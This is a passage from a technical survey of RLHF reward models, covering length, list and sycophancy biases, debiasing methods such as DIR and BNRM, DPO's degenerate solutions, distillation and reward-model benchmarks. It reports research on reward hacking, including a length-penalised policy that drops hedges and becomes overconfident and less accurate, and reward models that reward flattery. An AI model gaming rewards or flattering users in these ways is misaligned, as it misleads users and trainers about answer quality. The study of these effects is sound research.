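Real cases can be harder to classify. In Li and colleagues' training set, prompts averaged 623 tokens with their preferred responses and 707 with their rejected ones. Yet an ordinary reward model's scores correlated positively with length on RM-Bench, at 0.53. A few very long rejected responses could explain the averages even if the longer response was usually preferred, or the network may already have favoured length.

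### Length, format and flattery in current reward models

Researchers can isolate a feature's effect by comparing two versions of the same answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature and then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork data.

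The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. They disagreed least about lists, because people usually liked the lists too. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Three proprietary language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

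The training data contained some of the same preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. But the reward models relied on such features more than people did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people judging the rewritten pairs.

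*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured sycophancy by adding a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When a reward model had originally favoured the correct answer, it switched to the user's wrong one 22% to 55% of the time on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 25% to 87% of the time on multiple-choice mathematics problems, depending on the model.

Style can also outweigh correctness. RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the worse response is longer or better formatted, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models perform close to random guessing on them.

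### Changing the comparisons

One remedy is to add comparisons in which the response with the feature loses. If the long answer wins 61 of 100 pairs, adding 22 pairs in which it loses brings the record to 61 wins and 61 losses, and the length weight falls to zero. Adding 50 such pairs instead makes the weight −0.38, so the reward model penalises length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied this idea, called counterfactual data augmentation, to real comparisons. They selected pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen response to the altered one. To limit side effects, they also included ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena in the training data.

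Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the original models had favored lists as much as people did and flattery slightly less. The added pairs make overcorrection likely because the feature appears only in the losing response.

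### A separate score for length

Another approach gives the reward model two heads on the same network, one for content and one for length. During training, the sum of their scores predicts the raters' choices. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the content score alone. In the 61% example, perfect separation would put the 0.45 in the length head and the 1.39 for apparent quality in the content head.

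It is difficult to train the heads for these separate roles because both use the same hidden states and a thorough answer is usually also long. Li and colleagues also point out that a head that predicts a numerical score works better for length than for biases without a natural scale.

### DIR: hiding the bias from the reward model

Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, can use any bias that developers can label. Its goal is to maximise

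I( predicted choice ; prompt and responses ) − λ · I( predicted choice ; b )

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. The label b describes the bias in a pair, such as whether the preferred response is longer. The coefficient λ sets how strongly training suppresses the bias.

Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly. Minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first. To limit the second, DIR adds a small network that guesses b from the difference between the two responses' final hidden states. Each training step has three parts:

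1. The reward model computes hidden states for a batch of pairs.
2. The small network learns to guess each pair's label b from them.
3. The reward model updates to lower the Bradley-Terry loss and make the guesses less informative.

The penalty in the third part is the log-probability that the small network assigns to a pair's own label, minus the average log-probability it assigns to the labels of all pairs in the batch. If half the pairs have each label and the network gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or about 1.10. The penalty falls to zero when the network can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. Since the reward depends on the hidden states, it can't contain information about b that they lack.

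DIR with λ = 1 lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.533 to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods tested but still substantial. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy pairs, in which the better response also has the more attractive style.

The researchers planted the biases used in the sycophancy and format tests. For sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to responses in 40% of the data, placing it on the preferred response 70% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs where the worse response contained the phrase. The ordinary model chose the better response in 82.6% of these pairs, and DIR did so in 88.6%. A fixed opening phrase is much easier to label than subtler flattery.

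For format, they added pairs in which a response with bold text or lists beat a plain one. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data. The table shows how often each reward model then preferred the formatted version (50% is ideal) and its average score over four RewardBench categories.

| Method | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5 |
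| Ordinary fit, planted pairs removed | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4 |
| Earlier method for format bias | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7 |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7 |

Penalizing length and sycophancy together weakened each correction. Accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4%, compared with 88.6% under the sycophancy penalty alone, and the length correlation was 0.445, compared with 0.424 under the length penalty alone.

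### BNRM: a reward made of sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, do not label any bias. Their model, BNRM, replaces the usual linear head with

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Each of the K factors (1,024 in the paper's implementation) is meant to capture one property of a response. The activation θ measures how strongly the response has that property, and the weight Φ, which is the same for all responses, sets how much the property counts toward the reward. Neither θ nor Φ can be negative, so a flaw can lower the reward only by reducing the activation of factors that raise it.

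The method is Bayesian because the network predicts a distribution for each activation and learns one for each weight. Training maximises the expected log-probability of the raters' choices minus a small penalty for moving these distributions away from a fixed prior. The design encourages sparsity, with most activations and weights close to zero. If a factor for length has an activation of 3 but a weight of 0.01, it adds only 0.03 to the reward.

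However, sparsity alone does not identify which factors are spurious. In the 61% example, length helps predict the raters' choices, so fitting the model favors keeping it. BNRM can remove length only if other factors predict the choices well enough without it.

On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 with an ordinary Gemma 2B reward model to 0.123 with BNRM. Accuracy on those pairs rose only 2.7 points, from 33.6% to about 36%, so BNRM still chose the worse response nearly two times in three. A low length correlation is therefore not enough to make a reward model choose well. Accuracy improved more on other data. With 40,000 training comparisons, it rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on new pairs from the same source and from 70.3% to 83.6% on HHH-Alignment.

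### Whether the gains reach the policy

Both teams also trained policies with PPO, using 20,000 prompts and the same two starting models. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models. But the starting models' averages include a ninth test, ProcessBench, on which scores are low, and BNRM's do not. The table uses the eight tests shared by all the methods, which cover mathematics, knowledge, reading, coding and following instructions.

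| Reward used for PPO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 65.9 | 62.6 |
| Separate length head | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| Length weight that varies by prompt | 68.6 | 63.6 |
| DIR | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 62.3 |

DIR improved both policies. BNRM improved the first by 7.5 points but the second by only 0.2, so on the second it scored below the ordinary reward model. Nearly all of BNRM's gain on the first policy came from two tests. On one of them, TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the gain probably came from a change in how it presented its answers. The comparison between DIR and BNRM is uneven because BNRM's reward model for this test started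 from an existing high-scoring one.

In open-ended tests, a language model judge preferred the DIR policy's answers to those of the Llama 3.1 starting model 54.3% of the time. The DIR answers were also shorter, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the BNRM policy and its starting model, and on average preferred BNRM's in 51% of cases and the starting model's in 31%. Neither result isolates the effect of removing a bias, because the starting models had no further training.

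These policy results measure general ability and, for DIR, length. Li and colleagues did not train policies with their sycophancy and format corrections, and Bharadwaj and colleagues trained no policies.

### When people want the longer answer

All these methods depend on knowing which features are spurious, and length often isn't. Suppose a third of prompts ask for detail, and the longer answer wins 83% of the time on those prompts and 50% on the rest, or 61% overall. A single length weight would then be 0.45, which is too low for the prompts that ask for detail, where the right value is 1.59, and too high for the rest. Setting it to zero corrects the reward for two thirds of prompts and makes it worse for the others.

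*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues. Balancing the data by length and using a separate length head both reduced the correlation between reward and length. But both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Bu and colleagues' own method, which lets the length weight vary with the prompt, did better than the separate length head for one of the two policies reported and slightly worse for the other.

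The papers differ in how they decide what to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues ask people to judge pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which shows how much of a preference the reward model should keep, but their augmentation does not use that information and pushes every feature down. DIR leaves the choice to developers. Its 50% target makes sense when two responses differ only in bolding, but no such target exists for length, so developers have to choose λ by testing. BNRM does not require developers to name biases, but it gives them no direct way to protect a feature that people value. Methods that do name biases may favour those that are easy to count. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format bias by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

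A rubric lets developers state explicitly whether a behaviour should raise or lower the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits rubric weights to the preferences of an AI model that was given written principles discouraging sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The remedy is to require weights of zero or more for behaviours that developers want and zero or less for those they don't, so that the data determine only how much each behaviour matters. This works better for sycophancy than for length, because longer answers are better on some prompts and worse on others.

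### When the policy exploits something else

Even if developers correctly identify a spurious feature, removing it can lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty of λ points per 100 tokens.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
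| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate when it had to write answers itself. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the problem. The likely explanation is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models tend to favour confident ones, so dropping the hedges both reduced the penalty and raised the reward model's score. The study did not test this mechanism directly. It used one policy and one reward model, and the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

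A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method that fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, the strength of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Removing a direction associated with length from the hidden states worked better, and improved the selected responses for four of the five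 reward models. The same kind of correction was less reliable for sycophancy. In *One Bias After Another*, it cut one model's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test, but raised another model's from 75.6% to 88.7% on the mathematics problems.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, even one that uses the true reward, can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection. The same corrected reward model can produce any of these outcomes, depending on the reference policy. To tell them apart, developers need to train policies with and without the correction, then compare the policies on true reward and on the other features they might exploit.

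## Distilling the reward model into the policy

In PPO, the policy writes new responses throughout training and the reward model scores each one, which is slow and can be unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids these problems by fitting the policy directly to the raters' comparisons, with no separate reward model and no new responses. Distillation is a compromise in which developers still fit a reward model, but then train the policy to reproduce its scores on a fixed set of responses.

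### How DPO skips the reward model

DPO relies on the fact, described earlier, that every reward function equals the implicit reward of its own best policy plus β · log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt. In the three-response example at β = 1, the best policy's implicit rewards for A, B and C are about 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is about 1.31.

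The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore put the implicit reward of the policy π straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

If developers ran DPO at β = 1 on the 300 comparisons from the earlier worked fit, a fully flexible policy would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09. Fitting the rewards first and then applying the closed form gives the same result. But in that example, raters compared every pair of responses 100 times.

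### Why DPO can abandon good responses

Suppose instead that one rater prefers A to B, and nobody has compared C with anything. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss simplifies to −log( π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) ).

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 |
| Mostly A | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
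| Mostly C | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The loss depends only on how much more likely A, the preferred response, is than B. The policy that mostly gives C has the lowest loss, even though it almost never gives A and nobody has judged C.

Fisch and colleagues prove this in general for disjoint pairs, where no response appears in more than one comparison. If the policy can set each response's probability separately, the loss approaches its minimum when every rejected response's probability goes to zero. The preferred responses need only some positive probability, however small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the data. The coefficient β does not prevent this, because it affects how quickly training approaches the limit but not the limit itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 review of the mathematics, makes the related point that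 DPO's solutions include all the RLHF solutions and others.

Fisch and colleagues also use a toy policy, which picks each word independently, to show how training can move in this direction. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", and a rater prefers "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat" and lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount. It doesn't change the scores of "the" and "sat", because they appear in both sentences.

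| Change in the two scores | Probability of "the cat sat" | Probability of "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 90% |

The preferred response becomes more likely at first and then much less likely. In the toy model, the decline is faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping training early enough to limit harm to the similar pairs can therefore mean learning too little from the others.

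Preferred responses can also lose probability in language models, which take word order into account. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a 410-million-parameter model trained with DPO, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses could both fall even as the gap between them widened. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on this tendency.

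*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) traces the problem to responses that the loss leaves out. The paper rewrites the DPO loss as the sum of two terms, one that uses the raters' choices and one that keeps the policy near the reference policy. The second term needs no labels, so it could in principle cover every possible response, but standard DPO computes it only on the labelled ones.

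With full coverage, if an optimum exists, it multiplies the probability of every unjudged response by the same factor. It multiplies the probabilities of preferred responses by a larger factor and those of rejected responses by a smaller one. This rules out the policy that mostly gives C, which triples C's probability while cutting A's to a few thousandths of its original value. Covering every response is infeasible, so Guo and colleagues treat all the unjudged responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the judged responses.

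### Matching the reward model's scores

Fisch and colleagues keep DPO's implicit reward but replace the rater's choice with a numerical target from a reward model, which acts as a teacher. For two responses to the same prompt, their distillation loss is

( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − β · [ log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ] )²

The first bracket is the gap between the teacher's scores, and the rest is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards. In the three-response example with the true reward as teacher, the target gaps are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 2 for A and C. The reference policy's gaps are all zero, so its losses on the three pairs are 1, 1 and 4. At β = 1, the best policy's probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 have log-ratios that match the target gaps, so the loss is zero on every pair. No other policy has zero loss on every pair, because the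 gaps fix the ratios between the probabilities, and the probabilities must add up to one.

The same argument proves the main theorem of Fisch and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the reference policy can produce every response, that the teacher's scores are finite, and that the training pairs cover all pairs of possible responses to each prompt. Under these assumptions, the policy with the lowest distillation loss also maximises the KL-regularised objective for the teacher's reward. In principle, developers can therefore replace reinforcement learning with a simple regression.

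If the data contain only the pair A and B, any policy that makes A about 2.72 times as likely as B has zero loss, including one that gives A about 0.7%, B about 0.3% and C 99%. The example doesn't need every pair, because A with B and B with C would link all three responses. But ordinary preference data often have only one pair per prompt, which leaves most possible responses unlinked.

Distillation needs no human labels for its pairs, so developers can get closer to full coverage of possible responses by generating more responses to each prompt and scoring them with the reward model. *DDO-RM* (2026) likewise treats a reward model as a reusable source of scores for many generated candidates. Full coverage is still unattainable, and a real policy may be unable to match every difference in reward between paired responses. The result then depends on which pairs appear most often.

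### What can serve as the teacher

Developers compute the reward model's scores once, before training the policy, and can do so in parallel. The reward model is not part of the finished system, so it can be much larger than the policy. For example, a reward model with 70 billion parameters could be used to train a policy with 8 billion. In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so the two always have the same size.

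The theorem requires a finite score for each response, but the scores don't have to come from a Bradley-Terry model. Developers could distil a rubric score, the average score from an ensemble or a reward corrected for length, as long as they choose a β that suits the score's scale.

Fisch and colleagues show that identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, corresponds to a teacher that always scores the preferred response 1 and the rejected response 0. Every labelled pair then has a target gap of 1, which can produce odd results when pairs share responses. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, IPO puts A two points above C. If raters also prefer A to C, that gap shrinks to 1.33, even though the new label is further evidence that A is better, because the target for the new pair is also 1. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot produce conflicting targets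 like these.

### Whether finite scores are enough

Fisch and colleagues argue that any real-valued reward model avoids DPO's degenerate solutions, because its finite scores never require the policy to give a response zero probability. This is true of the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. DPO keeps widening the gap between them for as long as training continues, whereas distillation gives the policy no incentive to widen it beyond the gap set by the reward model's scores.

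But a finite gap can still be very large. If developers fit the reward model to the same disjoint pairs, its score differences also grow without limit as training continues. The table shows how many times more likely the preferred response becomes than under the reference policy when the policy matches the teacher exactly.

| Teacher's score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.63 (the earlier fit with a penalty) | 5 | 12 million |
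| 5 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

If the reward model scores the preferred response 10 points above the rejected one and β = 0.1, the distilled policy will almost never produce the rejected response. Distillation therefore protects against such extremes only when something, such as early stopping or a penalty, has kept the reward model's scores moderate. A separate reward model helps because developers can apply these restraints and test them on new comparisons before training the policy.

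The linear head may itself limit how much the scores grow. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same network on randomly flipped labels. The implicit model memorised all the labels, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. But Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models fitted nearly all their real training pairs, so scores like theirs could keep growing.

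Moderate scores also don't solve the problem of unjudged responses, because the policy that gives C 99% of the time matches a gap of 1 between A and B exactly.

### Pessimism over several reward models

Even a well-regularised teacher can be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues consider a set S of plausible reward models instead of one. They look for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the minimum over r in S of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) }

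Here E_π[r] and E_ref[r] are the average rewards of the new policy and the reference policy. Using the improvement over the reference policy instead of the raw reward cancels any constant difference between the reward models. A small set S may contain no good approximation to the true reward, but with a very large set, almost any change to the policy lowers the score from at least one reward model, so the policy hardly moves.

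Each reward model in S has its own best policy. According to a second theorem by Fisch and colleagues, the pessimistic solution is the one with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π) among these policies. This is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. It is large when the new policy assigns very low probability to responses that the reference policy often produces.

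The theorem also requires S to contain every weighted average of its members. Suppose there are two responses, and one reward model scores the first a point higher while the other scores the second a point higher. If the reference policy chooses each response half the time, any change to it lowers the expected reward under one of the models, so the pessimistic solution is to keep the reference policy. That policy is the best one for the average of the two reward models, but not for either model alone.

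For training, Fisch and colleagues use the loss

minimum over r in S of the distillation loss + γ · KL( π_ref ‖ π )

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Even with a single teacher, this loss has a pessimistic effect, because it is equivalent to considering every reward function that scores the training pairs similarly. The penalty also discourages the policy from moving all its probability to unjudged responses. The table compares three policies when the data contain only the pair A and B, with a target gap of 1.

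| Policy | A | B | C | Distillation loss | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Mostly C | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0 | 2.52 |
| Closest to the reference | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.08 |

The forward KL penalty favours the last policy, which leaves C at its original probability. That is reasonable when nobody has scored C, although C is actually the worst response. Adding the same penalty to ordinary DPO gives it a finite optimum for each pair.

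### Tests on summaries and chatbot answers

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons with an artificial length bias. They trained a gold reward model on human comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs. When one summary was at least 10% longer, the gold model preferred the longer one 61% of the time. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 comparisons, in which the share won by the longer summary ranged from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. The bias came only from the selection of pairs, since every label agreed with the gold model.

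The researchers compared DPO and IPO with four alternatives: distillation from one reward model, the same method with the forward KL penalty, distillation from an ensemble with that penalty, and DPO with the penalty but without distillation. All the policies started from Google's PaLM 2-XS, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The researchers used validation data to choose each method's settings and checkpoint, so DPO also benefited from early stopping.

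All the methods improved on the starting policy at every level of bias. Training sets in which shorter summaries usually won were the hardest, because the gold model tends to favour longer ones. When longer summaries won at most half the time, all three distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the ensemble was generally the best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the penalty alone did not improve on the distillation methods, so the teacher's scores seem to matter more than the penalty.

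The ensemble's success depended on the researchers knowing which bias to look for. They trained its five members on subsets in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. When the policy's training data favoured short summaries, the member that best matched the policy had often been trained on data that favoured long ones. An ensemble of different checkpoints from a single training run gave no improvement.

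Distillation helped much less on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias. A language model judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, preferred the ensemble-trained policy to the starting policy 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In a direct comparison, the ensemble-trained policy beat DPO 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9% of the time. The policy trained with a single teacher and DPO each won 48.2% of the time against the other.

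### When a separate reward model helps

A reward model fitted to the same comparisons as DPO contains no extra information about what raters prefer, so it isn't obvious why two-stage training should ever do better. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, how the two methods compare depends on what the reward model and the policy can each represent.

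| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if both networks can represent the same rewards |

With limited data, two-stage training can outperform DPO even when both networks are expressive enough. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose its first token based on how good the likely continuations are. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. After n comparisons, a practical method of fitting the reward model has an error of about √(k log d / n), while DPO's implicit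 reward has an error of at least about d/n.

With 10,000 features, 10 of which matter, and 10,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.1 for the explicit reward model and 1 for the implicit one, ignoring constants. But the explicit model's error bound shrinks more slowly as comparisons are added, so above roughly a million comparisons it no longer guarantees an advantage. In the researchers' experiments with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, explicit reward models did better than implicit ones as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000.

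Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods share an objective only if the best policy makes every preferred response more likely than the rejected one. This can fail when the reference policy rarely produces the preferred response. In the earlier example, where the reference policy gave A only 1%, the best policy at β = 1 still made B more likely, although A was better. DPO's loss can fall during training while B remains more likely than A.

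But with exact Bradley-Terry probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest at that same policy. The example therefore shows a drawback of staying close to a poor reference policy, which both DPO and RLHF do.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of a separate reward model by comparing DPO with iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. They ran three rounds with models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods used the same original comparisons, labelled by a gold reward model, and iterative DPO did better. The separate reward model also predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. The researchers attribute the gain partly to the separate reward model and partly to training on the policy's own responses.

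### Distilling probabilities instead of scores

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way to use the reward model without generating new responses. Their method, DP3O, gives each labelled pair a soft target:

target probability = α + (1 − α) · p

Here p is the teacher's probability for the rater's choice, and α sets how much the original label counts. If α is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the policy's implicit reward should give the rater's choice a probability of 0.8. The table shows the gain in gold reward over the starting policy for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also flipped some labels to test robustness.

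| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time without flips, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Score distillation (Fisch and colleagues) | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 1.71 | 0.82 | −1.50 | 2.67 |

Both forms of distillation beat DPO at every noise level. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but iterative DPO was clearly better when no labels were flipped. It failed badly when 45% of the labels were wrong, because it treats an unreliable reward model's choice as certain, which does more harm than a soft target near 50%.

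On larger models, score distillation did better than DPO with Mistral 7B but worse with Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral 7B, DPO scored 15.1%, score distillation 16.6% and DP3O 17.6%. With Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 18.2%, score distillation 17.3% and DP3O 19.3%.

One possible reason is that the two losses treat extreme scores differently. Suppose the teacher's gap is 8 points on one pair and 0 on another, while the policy's gaps are 5 and 0.5. The squared loss is 9 on the first pair, 36 times the 0.25 on the second. As probabilities, though, the teacher and the policy almost agree on the first pair (99.97% and 99.3%) and differ more on the second (50% and 62%). A loss on probabilities is therefore about six times larger on the second pair. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also proposes distilling a reward model's preference probabilities.

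### Distilling over several rounds

Developers can also repeat distillation with new responses from the latest policy, which helps meet the theorem's coverage requirement. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this benefit for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They use a number C that grows when the starting policy rarely produces the kinds of responses that reveal the best policy. To get within a distance ε of the best policy, a method limited to the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Sampling from the latest policy makes each batch more informative than the last, so C is multiplied only by a logarithm of 1/ε instead of by 1/ε², although a separate term in 1/ε² remains.

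Repeated distillation can go wrong if each round measures the policy's implicit reward against the previous policy, because each round then adds the full reward again. K rounds therefore have the same effect as dividing β by K. In the three-response example at β = 1, the probability of A rises from 0.665 after one round to 0.867 after two and 0.993 after five. REBEL, a 2024 algorithm, measures the implicit reward against the previous policy, using the same squared loss as Fisch and colleagues.

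Kim and colleagues describe two remedies. Developers can measure the implicit reward against the original reference policy in every round, or they can subtract from the teacher's scores the implicit reward the policy has already gained. The researchers tried both on Llama 3 8B Instruct. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With the subtraction, REBEL was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The differences are small but in the predicted direction.

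The theory also predicts that distillation learns faster than DPO from the same reward model, because exact scores contain no labelling noise. The experiments do not clearly confirm this. After three rounds, DPO had a win rate of 45.4% when adjusted for length and 43.5% unadjusted. Preference distillation, with the original policy as its reference, had 44.0% and 44.1%.

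## How to tell whether a reward model is a good training target

Training a policy is expensive, so developers want to know in advance whether a reward model will produce a good one. The usual test is accuracy, but reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Developers can compute accuracy from labels alone, without knowing the true reward. It depends only on the order of the scores, although the gaps between them also matter for the KL-regularised objective.

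*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by presenting four responses to most prompts, only one of them correct. The reward model passes if it scores that response highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would pass only 73% of these tests.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unreleased conversations with chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The ties questions have several right answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". For these, the benchmark tests whether a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and whether that gap is wider than the spread among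 the right answers' scores.

RewardBench 2 was still standard in late 2026, when *RM-OPD* (2026) included it among eight test suites. Newer benchmarks mostly cover specific areas. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists benchmarks for instruction following, images, document retrieval and agents, and adds one for law. The table uses figures from *Skill-RM* (2026) to compare one of the strongest conventional reward models with a newer language model judge.

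| Benchmark | Task | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Skill-RM, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Find the correct response among four | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| RM-Bench | Prefer the correct response whatever its style | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| JudgeBench | Find the factually or logically correct response of two | 80.0 | 82.1 |

The Skywork model already led Malik and colleagues' ranking with 84.1, so the top score has barely changed. In that ranking, the model scored lowest on precise instructions, at 66.3.

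Scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if researchers used the same format. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 in Malik and colleagues' tests but 90.1 in *R-Align* (2026), because Lai, Huang and colleagues split each set of four responses into three pairs and left out the ties.

### How well benchmark scores predict trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts results in practice. For best-of-n sampling, they used one 8-billion-parameter policy to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

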